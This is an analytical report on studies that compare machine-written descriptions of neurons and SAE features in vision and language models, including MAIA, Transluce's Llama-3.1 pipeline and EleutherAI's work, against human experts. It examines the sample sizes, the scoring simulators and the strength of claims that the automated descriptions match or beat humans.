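The table gives the average activation on the images that fit each description best, followed by the average on those that fit it least. CLIP-Dissect, an older method that picks its label from a list of candidates, appears in the 2025 revision of the paper. Shaham and colleagues' averages for DINO don't match their layer-by-layer scores, so the DINO column uses averages recalculated from those scores.

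| Source of the description | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 2.75 / −0.55 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.46 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |

The human experts did best on ResNet-152 and DINO, and MAIA slightly outperformed them on CLIP. The experts' published average on DINO is 1.97, almost the same as MAIA's 1.93, but the layer scores imply a larger gap.

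These are raw activations, which are much larger for some neurons than for others. Shaham and colleagues therefore also divided each neuron's activations by its 95th percentile, for ResNet-152 and CLIP, and the gaps widened. On ResNet-152, the experts' best-fitting images scored 2.34 and MAIA's scored 1.63. On CLIP, the experts' scored 1.40 and MAIA's scored 1.90. The averages across the two models are close because the experts had a sizable lead on one and MAIA had a sizable lead on the other.

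Chance could have produced either lead. On DINO, most of the experts' advantage comes from a single layer, in which they described only about six neurons. The published averages for MAIA and the experts may also cover different neurons. Weighting each ResNet-152 layer's score by how many of the 100 sampled neurons it contains reproduces MAIA's published average of 3.50, but gives 4.03 for the experts instead of the published 4.15. MAIA's average probably covers all 100 neurons, while the experts' covers only the quarter they described. If those neurons happened to have high activations, the experts gained an advantage unrelated to their descriptions.

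CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, produced a slightly larger gap than MAIA between the best-fitting and worst-fitting images on ResNet-152 and CLIP. MAIA had a clear advantage over it only on DINO. Either MAIA's experiments added little on the other two models, or the scoring method doesn't capture what they added. A later crowdsourced study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), also tested MAIA, with the newer GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V.

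The experiments did seem to help on another task. Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to find neurons that recognize a dog breed whatever the background. A classifier built on the 22 neurons it chose reached 83.7% accuracy on test images with changed backgrounds. Accuracy was 69.0% when GPT-4V chose neurons from exemplars alone and 78.6% with MILAN's choices, but the comparison included no human experts.

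Using GPT-4 may also have biased the expert comparison in MAIA's favor. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, and GPT-4 both wrote the prompts and matched them to the descriptions. GPT-4 may match prompts more readily to a related model's descriptions than to an expert's. Shaham and colleagues didn't test for this.

The choice of image generator may matter too. In a separate test on the neurons that the experts had described, MAIA's ResNet-152 score rose from 3.56 to 4.64 when it used DALL-E 3 instead of its usual generator, Stable Diffusion. That is higher than the experts' 4.15, but they had used the standard tools. DALL-E 3 also produced the scoring images, so MAIA had already used images from the same generator as the test. On DINO, MAIA scored slightly lower with DALL-E 3.

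### Neurons with a known description

Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons that, like OpenAI's neuron puzzles, have a known correct description. Each one is software that searches an image for a concept specified in words, then outputs a confidence score for whether the concept is present and a mask showing where. MAIA and the experts could experiment on these neurons just as they did on real ones.

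About half of the synthetic neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes or pizza. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. A third kind responds to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog when there is a leash in the picture. The experts again described a quarter of the neurons, or about 21.

Ten workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each comparison by looking at the true label with two of the descriptions and choosing the one that matched it better. For a neuron whose true label was "tail", one pair was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time, the experts to MILAN 83% of the time, and MAIA to the experts 53% of the time. Shaham and colleagues also ran their image-based test on the synthetic neurons, and again found that MAIA did about as well as the experts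 and better than MILAN.

The test on synthetic neurons is stronger than the one on real neurons because the judges can see the correct answer. If every description of a real neuron misses half of what activates it, the image-based test may not reveal this. With a synthetic neuron, the judges can see that "trucks" is only half of "trucks or trains". A wrong description should also lose, even if it sounds like an annotator wrote it.

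But the forced choice shows only which description is better, and the judges have to pick one even when both are poor. An earlier agent from the same group took a more demanding test on *FIND*, the benchmark of generated functions, and The Decoder reports that it failed to describe nearly half of the functions. There is no such figure for MAIA or the experts on the synthetic neurons, so a preference of 53% could mean that both were nearly always right or that both often missed part of the answer.

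Synthetic neurons are also easier to describe in some ways. Like the puzzles, they always have a short correct description, and the software can detect only fairly simple concepts. It can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by bicycle wheels and flower petals. The spoke-like pattern would be a good test of insight, because the explainer would have to notice a shape that no ordinary object word covers.

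The concepts came from the Mechanical Turk descriptions that MILAN had learned from, so the correct answers used a vocabulary it knew. If anything, this should have helped MILAN, but it lost clearly to both MAIA and the experts. The ability to run experiments therefore probably made a real difference on these neurons.

### Does "comparable" mean equal?

According to the abstract of *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, MAIA's descriptions are "comparable to those generated by expert human experimenters". MIT CSAIL's project page of the same name is more cautious, saying that MAIA's labels for real neurons are comparable to the experts' "in many cases".

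The study is too small to show that the two are equal. Ten judgments on each of about 21 neurons make about 210 judgments. If these were all independent, the 95% confidence interval around MAIA's 53% would run from about 46% to 60%. But ten people looking at the same two descriptions will often agree, so the judgments aren't independent. If all ten always agreed, there would effectively be 21 observations, and the interval would run from about 32% to 74%. The paper gives a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a 95% interval on this many judgments.

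To show that two explainers are equally good, researchers would need to decide in advance how small a difference to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Ignoring differences of up to five percentage points either way would require about 380 independent judgments, even if the observed preference were exactly 50%. Ten judges who tend to agree on each neuron don't provide ten independent judgments, so researchers could need expert descriptions of hundreds of neurons rather than 21.

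The data rule out a very large gap between MAIA and the experts on the synthetic neurons. Judges preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, which is well above chance even if each neuron counts only once, so the test could detect a difference of that size. If the experts had been as far ahead of MAIA, judges would have preferred MAIA about 17% of the time, which is outside even the widest interval above. The uncertainty is greater on real neurons, because the scores have no error margins and which one leads depends on the model.

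Each neuron had only one expert description, so the results can't show whether a poor description was due to a difficult neuron or to an expert doing worse than usual. They also don't show how much the eight researchers differed from one another, and the best of them may have been well ahead of MAIA. A researcher who spent weeks on a single neuron might do better still, but the study didn't test this.

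## Did automated descriptions of Llama neurons beat a human expert?

In a 2024 study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, machine-written descriptions scored slightly higher than a human expert's, averaging 0.61 against 0.55 on an automated simulation score. But the automated method made 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert made about three. The model that computed the scores was also trained for that task on machine-written descriptions.

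Choi and colleagues did the study at Transluce, an AI research organization. Their human baseline was stronger than the one OpenAI used in 2023, when paid contractors outscored GPT-4 at describing GPT-2 neurons. The Transluce expert was one of the study's authors and could score a description, revise it and score it again.

### How the pipeline writes a description

Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, because each activation is the product of two numbers computed from the state $z$ that enters the neuron's layer:

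$$a(z) = \text{SiLU}(w_1^\top z)\cdot(w_2^\top z)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative numbers close to zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the product can be too. Choi and colleagues therefore describe the two ends of each neuron's range separately. One neuron, for example, has its highest activations on text about the "east coast" and the "eastern sierra", and its lowest on text about Portland and Puget Sound in the Pacific Northwest. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron needs two descriptions.

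Choi and colleagues drew the exemplars from about a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text, which they split into three equal parts. They gave the explainer exemplars from the first part, used the second to choose among candidate descriptions, and used the third for the comparison with the expert.

The explainer is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt contains 10 to 20 exemplars with delimiters around the most active tokens, plus one worked example from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles. The pipeline then runs the explainer many times on the same neuron, changing the exemplars and the worked example each time. These are five of the descriptions it produced for one neuron, slightly shortened, with their scores:

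| Description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Only one in five attempts found the pattern, but the pipeline keeps just the highest-scoring description, so one successful attempt is enough.

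Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator that predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token, because scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model, as OpenAI did, would have been too slow. Ideally, a simulator is trained on accurate descriptions, but having people write them is expensive, so they trained theirs in two stages. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, of about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained a second simulator on the top-ranked descriptions. The scores in the final results come from this second simulator.

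The last step is distillation, training a model to imitate selected outputs of another model or of an earlier version of itself. Choi and colleagues took 50 GPT-4o-mini descriptions for each end of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best description from each set of 50. The original model would need to generate about 150 descriptions per neuron to match the fine-tuned model's results with 50. For the published database, the fine-tuned model generated 25 descriptions for each end of every neuron.

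Some of the pipeline's design choices make sense only because it keeps the best of many attempts. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered the scores, and so did adding more worked examples. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidates less varied, though they note that this can't explain why extra worked examples lowered scores even with a single attempt. OpenAI's layout, with each token followed by its activation, also scored lower than highlighting. Lee and colleagues found the same for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, and the best layout may depend on the explainer and the component. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), a broader study of prompts for SAE features sometimes contradicted Choi and colleagues, especially on how to present activations.

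The whole database cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for the computers that ran the simulator, or about $0.046 per neuron. The expert spent 3.6 minutes on one end of a neuron. At that pace, describing both ends of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

### The expert

Four experts first described several randomly chosen neurons. The expert who consistently scored highest then spent six hours describing 100 more neurons, drawn at random from all layers, with one end of each neuron chosen at random.

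The expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer but not the machine's descriptions. They could use the simulator to score a description on the second part of the data and then try to improve it. On average, they wrote and scored 3.01 descriptions per neuron.

The human expert and the automated method saw the same exemplars, so neither could gain from getting better examples by chance. Feedback from the simulator also made the comparison fairer by letting the expert tune descriptions to the score, which OpenAI's contractors and the eight experts in the MAIA study could not do.

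Choosing the best of four experts raised the human baseline, which makes the machine's lead more impressive. But the selection used the simulator's scores, so it favored the person whose descriptions worked best with the simulator, who may not have been the one who best understood the neurons. The expert was also an author, which probably helped, since an author would have known how the scoring worked. An author also has an interest in the pipeline doing well, although the scores left little room for favoritism.

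The results cover only one expert, so they can't show how the machine compares with experts in general. Choi and colleagues don't report the other three experts' scores, so it's unclear whether 0.55 is typical of a good annotator or well above average. The study also doesn't show what the expert could have done with more time, or with the freedom to run experiments, which MAIA's experts had.

### The scores

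For each neuron, Choi and colleagues used the second part of the data to pick the best automated description and the expert's best description, then scored both on the third part. They repeated the scoring with another simulator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted with OpenAI's method and did not fine-tune. The last column of the table is calculated from their p-values.

| Simulator | Machine | Expert | Neurons on which the machine scored higher | p-value | Standardized difference |
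|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 0.000000004 | 0.65 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The p-values come from a paired t-test, which works with the difference $D$ between the machine's score and the expert's on each neuron. If $\bar{D}$ is the average difference, $s_D$ the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of neurons, then

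$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the standardized difference, the average lead divided by its standard deviation across neurons. With 100 neurons, the first p-value corresponds to a $t$ of about 6.5 and a $d$ of 0.65, and the second to a $t$ of about 2.4 and a $d$ of 0.24. If the differences were normally distributed, these values would put the machine ahead on about 74 and 60 neurons, close to the actual 75 and 65.

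The first p-value is very small, so the lead is unlikely to have come from the choice of neurons, but that doesn't mean the lead is large. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.06 gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.08. For the second simulator, the gap is 0.04 and the interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.07, so the difference could be negligible. Both intervals account for how the gap might vary with a different sample of neurons, but not with a different expert.

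The averages are probably more reliable than the results for individual neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues found that when they redrew the examples, average scores for SAE features stayed fairly stable, but the reliability of individual features' simulation scores was about zero. Choi and colleagues found much more stable scores for their neurons. The machine descriptions' scores on the second and third parts of the data were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average. This may be partly because Choi and colleagues drew their exemplars from a very large collection of text, while van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 short sequences. Still, 0.04 is not much smaller than the gap between the machine and the expert, so chance could have noticeably distorted the result if Choi and colleagues had reported scores on the same texts they used to select the descriptions.

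One of their published examples shows that a gap of this size can mean little. The neuron is active on text about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward. The automated description was "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three examples, and it scored 0.83. The expert also identified terms related to reinforcement learning, but listed seven examples, including "efficiency" and "outcome measures", and scored 0.74. Both descriptions name the same concept, so the 0.09 difference must come from the details, perhaps because some of the expert's examples also occur in text where the neuron is inactive.

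### Twenty-five attempts against three

The machine's extra attempts could have put it ahead even if it was no better than the expert. Suppose the two are equally good, and the scores of their attempts at a neuron are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The best of the expert's three attempts would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the machine's 25 would average 1.97 above it, so the machine would lead by about 1.12 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 0.05, that lead would be 0.056, nearly the whole gap of 0.06.

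The 0.05 is an illustration, because Choi and colleagues don't report the typical spread. If the real spread was larger, the expert's average attempt may have been better than the machine's. Scores for the "ab" neuron spread much further, from 0.01 to 0.86, but Choi and colleagues chose it as an example, and the fine-tuned explainer may be more consistent.

Rewording a description might by itself produce a spread of 0.05 in its scores. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased descriptions of SAE features, stable differences between features accounted for 86% of the variance in simulation scores on one model and 93% on the other. If those differences had a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation from paraphrasing would be about 0.08 on the first model and 0.055 on the second. With 25 attempts, a machine could then gain several hundredths through lucky phrasing alone.

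The normal distribution is also a poor model for neurons like the "ab" one, where an attempt either finds the pattern or misses it. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-five chance of finding it. At least one of three attempts would succeed 49% of the time, and at least one of 25 would succeed 99.6% of the time, so a writer who is usually wrong can look almost perfect after 25 attempts.

Two features of the study make these estimates less certain. The expert's attempts weren't independent, because the expert saw each score before writing the next description. Three guided revisions could help more than three independent attempts, especially if a low score led the expert to abandon a wrong idea, or less if the expert changed only a word or two. Final scoring on new text also removes some of the benefit of extra attempts. If half of the variance between attempts were due to luck with the selection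 texts, only half of the machine's 0.056 lead would carry over to the third part of the data.

A better check would compare the expert with the machine's best of three attempts on the same 100 neurons. Choi and colleagues had most of what this required, since they measured how the machine's score grows with the number of attempts. On 2,000 neurons, the original GPT-4o-mini's score grew according to a power law, with rapid gains from the first few extra attempts and smaller gains later. But they compared the machine with the expert only at 25 attempts.

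Whether the extra attempts are unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Twenty-five attempts at describing one end of a neuron cost about two cents, so someone who needs a database of descriptions can reasonably treat them as part of the method, just as the expert's revisions are part of the expert's method. But the unequal number of attempts makes it hard to tell from the result whether GPT-4o-mini is better than an expert at working out what a neuron responds to.

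There is some evidence that the pipeline's descriptions are better by a measure that doesn't use a simulator. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared Transluce's descriptions with ones that GPT-4o-mini wrote in a single attempt. For each description, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. In a sample of 2,560 neurons, 89.8% of Transluce's descriptions passed, compared with 85.6% of the single-attempt ones.

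At least some of the pipeline's advantage over a single attempt therefore remains under a different test. The advantage is modest, and the test is easy because a description that is too broad can still pass and random guessing would pass about half the time. The test also can't separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two kinds of machine-generated descriptions, so their result doesn't show how the expert would have done.

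### A judge trained on machine-written descriptions

The fine-tuned simulator learned from descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and the explainer in the comparison was a fine-tuned version of the same model. The simulator may therefore have learned how GPT-4o-mini tends to use particular phrases. For example, if GPT-4o-mini often writes "technical terms" for neurons that are active on only one or two words per passage, the simulator could learn to predict few activations from that phrase. An expert who used the phrase for a neuron that is active on all technical terms would then get a lower score for an equally accurate description.

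The explainer had also adapted to the simulator. It learned from about 4,000 descriptions that the simulator had ranked best out of roughly 200,000. The expert learned from the scores of about 300 descriptions, plus those from the initial trial. With so few examples, even a talented annotator would struggle to learn as thoroughly which descriptions score well with the simulator.

Choi and colleagues added the prompted Llama-3.1-70B as a second simulator to address the first problem. This model had not been trained on GPT-4o-mini's neuron descriptions, and the automated descriptions still had the higher average when it was the simulator. Familiarity with GPT-4o-mini's phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

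It is harder to tell whether that familiarity explains part of the machine's lead. The lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 when the simulator changed, but all the scores fell, and as a share of the expert's score the lead was about 11% with the first simulator and 12% with the second. The standardized difference fell from 0.65 to 0.24, mainly because the differences varied more between neurons with the second simulator (a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.09 with the first). This could mean that the first simulator was consistently biased, or only that the second was worse at its task and gave noisier scores.

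Using a second simulator also doesn't correct for the unequal number of attempts, because the machine's description was still selected as the best of 25 attempts. It doesn't fully remove the first simulator's influence either, because the explainer had already been trained on that simulator's selections.

In a later experiment, a trained explainer outscored the descriptions it had learned from. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used labels from Neuronpedia to train a simulator with Transluce's method. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce those labels when given the direction of an SAE feature. On 1,550 features not seen in training, the explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 out of 100 and the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3.

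Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels. A model trained on many noisy labels can learn the general pattern and avoid some individual mistakes, so its descriptions may really have been better. But such a model will also tend to use typical phrasing, which a simulator trained on the same kind of label should apply most easily. The score doesn't separate these two effects. The Transluce result has the same ambiguity, because the expert was the only participant who hadn't trained on that kind of text.

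Fine-tuning a simulator also risks teaching it to predict activations without using the description. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored passages, then trained the same kind of scorer without descriptions. The second scorer reached 83% of the first one's score on new items. It could exploit the fact that the strongest activation was usually in the middle of the passage, but Choi and colleagues didn't crop their texts that way.

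Their test texts could offer a different shortcut. They used 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones, and Chen found that such a mix can be informative in itself. In OpenAI's GPT-2 data, where the strongly activating texts come first, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and nowhere else scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Llama's simulator received each text separately, so it couldn't use their order, but it might have learned which kinds of text and token tend to have high activations.

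Any such shortcut would raise both the machine's and the expert's scores, so it wouldn't create a gap between them. But 0.61 and 0.55 would then partly reflect what the simulator has learned about neurons in general. Chen tests for this by scoring each neuron with another neuron's description and measuring how far the score falls. With an 8-billion-parameter open model as the simulator and ordinary passages of text, the average fell from 0.194 to 0.019, which shows that almost all of the score came from the descriptions. Choi and colleagues don't report a test like this for their simulator.

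The simulator's effect is also a reason not to compare 0.61 directly with the 0.15 that GPT-4 averaged on GPT-2. The machine's score on the same 100 neurons fell from 0.61 to 0.38 when only the simulator changed. The two studies also used different subject models and different text.

Choi and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned simulator might learn to reward wording that means little to a human reader. OpenAI had used human ratings to check for this problem, but Transluce's study has none. The machine's and the expert's descriptions tended to score high on the same neurons, which Choi and colleagues consider a good sign but not proof that the simulator's scores match human judgment. The overlap might only reflect that some neurons are easier to describe than others.

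### "Similar quality" or "out-perform"?

Choi and colleagues make a stronger claim in their results section than in the opening or introduction of their study. In the opening, they say that the automated descriptions have "similar quality to a human expert on automated metrics". In the introduction, they say that the descriptions are qualitatively similar to human ones and score slightly better. In the heading of the results section, they say that the descriptions "out-perform human descriptions", and in the text below it they add that the descriptions do so "consistently".

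"Slightly better on automated metrics" fits the evidence best. "Consistently" overstates the result, since the automated descriptions failed to beat the expert's on 25 neurons with one simulator and on 35 with the other. The scores also don't establish "similar quality" if that means readers would find the two equally informative, because nobody rated the descriptions blind to who had written them.

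In December 2024, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the study, gave a talk called *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The abstract says that the descriptions are "at or slightly above human quality", but it leaves out that the measure was an automated score, that one person wrote the human descriptions, and that the machine had many more attempts.

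Steinhardt adds that the pipeline is cheap and consists of open models with 8 billion parameters, but the descriptions in the comparison with the expert came from GPT-4o-mini, which isn't open. Transluce also trained an open explainer of that size, using GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored a little higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. It would probably have done about as well against the expert, though Choi and colleagues report no human comparison for it.

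In 2025, researchers seem to have drawn on Transluce's method and data more than on its claim about human quality. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reused the descriptions and explained that each had been selected as the best of several candidates, the condition most relevant to the human comparison. *Circuit Insights* describes the study as work on fine-tuning and prompt design. Li and colleagues, who include Steinhardt and another of the original authors, cite it for how they trained their simulator. None of these papers presents the study as showing that automated descriptions beat human experts. Transluce's launch letter calls the descriptions "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other automated methods rather than with human experts.

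Later work has used the descriptions on material that the comparison with the expert didn't cover. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses them to classify the neurons that are active when the model answers moral questions. The paper says its authors didn't check individual descriptions on those questions. It also groups similar descriptions and has GPT-4o-mini write a title for each group, without testing the titles against any neuron's activations. Transluce's scores are for descriptions of single neurons, so they don't show how accurate the titles are.

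## In other tests, did humans write the rival descriptions or only judge them?

In most other tests, people only judged machine-written descriptions, and in some they took no part. The main exception is EleutherAI's work on SAE features, where human-written descriptions did about as well as machine-written ones on fuzzing and detection, and better on simulation. Papers on several newer systems report large improvements over earlier machine-written labels, but these comparisons don't show how well a person would have done.

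### One person and 35 features

EleutherAI announced in July 2024 that "explanations found by LLMs are similar to explanations found by humans". Gonçalo Paulo, who also ran the scoring experiments, wrote all the human descriptions. He described 35 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2, while the language models described 350. EleutherAI published the scores only as a chart, with wider error bars for Paulo's scores because his sample was smaller.

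"Similar" here refers to the scores. Paulo and a model could have described the same feature quite differently and their descriptions could still have scored the same. EleutherAI doesn't report comparing the descriptions themselves.

Thirty-five features are also too few to rule out a meaningful difference. In a later paper by Paulo and colleagues, the spread of fuzzing scores corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the GPT-2 scores varied as much, the difference between the human and machine averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. In the later paper, descriptions by Llama 70b scored 0.06 higher on fuzzing than those by the much smaller Llama 8b. The 2024 test could therefore have missed a gap nearly that large.

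The test also used random counterexamples, so a precise description would score little better than a vague one. EleutherAI tried a harder version of detection on machine-written descriptions, taking counterexamples from the ten most similar features, and accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. Similar features are often active on the same text, so flaws in the descriptions don't account for all of that drop. But if Paulo's descriptions were better at distinguishing a feature from similar ones, the original test would hardly have shown it.

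### A hundred features

The later paper has a larger human sample of 100 features, though Paulo and colleagues don't say who described them. These are the median scores:

| Writer of the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
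| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

For the embedding score, a small model turns the description and the passages into vectors, and the score is high if the activating passages lie closer to the description than the other passages do. This score correlated only weakly with human ratings (rank correlation 0.32), so the human's narrow lead on it is weak evidence that the human wrote better descriptions.

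Paulo and colleagues conclude that descriptions by Claude and Llama 70b are similar to those by a human. This holds for fuzzing and detection, where the medians differ by at most 0.01, but on simulation the human scored 0.06 higher than Claude. Choi and colleagues reported an equally large lead for their machine over their expert. Their machine could choose from 25 descriptions of each Llama neuron, while the models that Paulo and colleagues tested apparently wrote one per feature.

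It is unclear whether the human's lead on simulation is due to chance. Paulo and colleagues give a range of 0.32 to 0.39 around the human median and 0.28 to 0.32 around Claude's, and say these ranges cover the middle half of the scores. If so, chance could hardly explain the gap. But individual features discussed elsewhere in the paper have simulation scores from 0.04 to 0.73, so it would be surprising if half of all features fell within such narrow ranges. If the ranges instead show the uncertainty in the medians, the lead is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

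The scores also depend on the simulator. When Claude replaced Llama 70b in that role, the median score for the same kind of machine-written description rose from 0.29 to 0.33, an increase of more than half the human's lead.

Even so, a person could plausibly do better on simulation without doing better on fuzzing. One feature in the paper responds to web addresses, and its machine-written description, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to distinguish highlighted links from other highlighted text. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of the link activated the feature, which the description left out. A person who identified the right part would score much higher on simulation but barely higher on fuzzing.

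On SAE features, human-written and automated explanations tied on the two easier tests, and the human-written ones may have done better on the harder test. The background of the person or people who wrote them is unknown, as is the number of attempts they made.

### Newer systems compete with machine-written labels

Later work on SAE features mostly uses the labels on Neuronpedia as a baseline. GPT-4o-mini writes these labels by default, though some features also have labels from stronger models.

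In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that tests its own explanations, much as MAIA does for image neurons. GPT-5 proposes several explanations from ten exemplars, writes sentences to test each one, and receives the feature's activations on those sentences. It then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation and combines the ones that survive.

Neuronpedia labeled one feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

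Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both methods. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a model from the description alone, that push the feature above half of its highest activation on the exemplars. Predictive accuracy is a form of simulation score. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

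The gain is much larger on the score that, like SAGE itself, involves writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. Because both sides used GPT-5, the result is good evidence that experiments help. But a person who could test "won't" might have narrowed the description just as well. Unlike the MAIA study, this one had no human-written descriptions and no human judges.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) relied even more on machine-written labels. They trained a model to describe a feature from its direction in the network's internal state, without showing it any exemplars. They took the training descriptions from Neuronpedia and used a language model to filter out the less reliable ones. In the main evaluation, another language model judged whether each new description agreed with Neuronpedia's label for the feature.

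The largest version agreed with up to 56.1% of the labels in a broad sample that had passed a strict quality filter. On a smaller set of low-numbered features, which the SAE's training method prioritizes, it reached 80.5%. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a description is correct, since the labels are guesses from exemplars. If the trained model corrected a wrong label, that would count as a failure.

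MILAN's evaluation had the same weakness, except that its reference descriptions came from people. The SAEVerbalizer score measures how well one machine reproduces another's labels, so it can't show that either has matched a human writer. Li and colleagues' trained explainer outscored the labels it had learned from, but that comparison also used Neuronpedia's labels as the rival and included no human-written descriptions.

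### Can people use the descriptions?

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included people only as readers. Its explainer is also first trained on Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate descriptions of each feature, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. Further training favors candidates whose texts strongly activate the feature over plausible ones whose texts don't.

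In the human test, three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they saw a description and two texts on similar subjects, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and had to pick the activating text. He and colleagues hid which method had written each description and randomized the order. Guessing would get 25 right on average. The last column below estimates how often the description was enough to identify the right text, assuming annotators guessed the rest of the time.

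| Source of the description | Correct out of 50 | Choices settled by the description |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 24% |

The Claude and GPT descriptions are presumably the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote for Neuronpedia, which He and colleagues used in their main experiments. Activation Oracles is a system that trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations.

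The default labels, which newer systems often try to beat, helped the annotators with only about a quarter of the choices. For one feature, the default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", while SAEExplainer's description named the Dart programming language. The default label gives little help to a reader choosing between two passages about programming. A new system could easily improve on labels like this and still write much worse descriptions than a careful person would.

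SAEExplainer's lead over the default labels is too large to be chance, but its six-point lead over Claude is less certain. If all 150 judgments of each method were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that lead would run from about −2 to 14 percentage points. He and colleagues don't report how much the annotators agreed or what their backgrounds were.

Because the two texts were on similar subjects, the test penalizes descriptions that are too broad. It is worse at detecting descriptions that are too narrow, because the correct text always activated the feature strongly, and a description that covered only the strongest activations could still do well. SAEExplainer's training may encourage such descriptions, since it rewards the highest activation that a candidate's texts produce. He and colleagues found a trade-off between maximizing activation and capturing a feature's broader meaning.

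### Five doctors and thirty passages

*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) reports a reader test with specialists. Bouchacourt and Brison, who work at the healthcare technology company Doctolib, trained SAEs on the vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. A small medical language model, MedGemma, described each SAE feature based on passages and questions that activated it.

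Five medical experts read a description and a passage, then rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active on it. The test covered 30 features, with 15 activating and 15 non-activating passages. When Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the five ratings, the result was correct for 27 of the 30 passages. The three errors were all activating passages rated as non-activating. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a random activating passage had a 92% chance of getting a higher average rating than a random non-activating one.

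This is good evidence that doctors can use some of these descriptions, but weak evidence about the typical feature. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automated interpretability scores. The SAE in their main interpretability tests had 3,072 features, so 60 would be about 2% of them. Averaging five opinions cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single doctor would probably do worse. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. The clinicians also work with Doctolib, though a bias in its favor would be hard to act on in a task with right and wrong answers.

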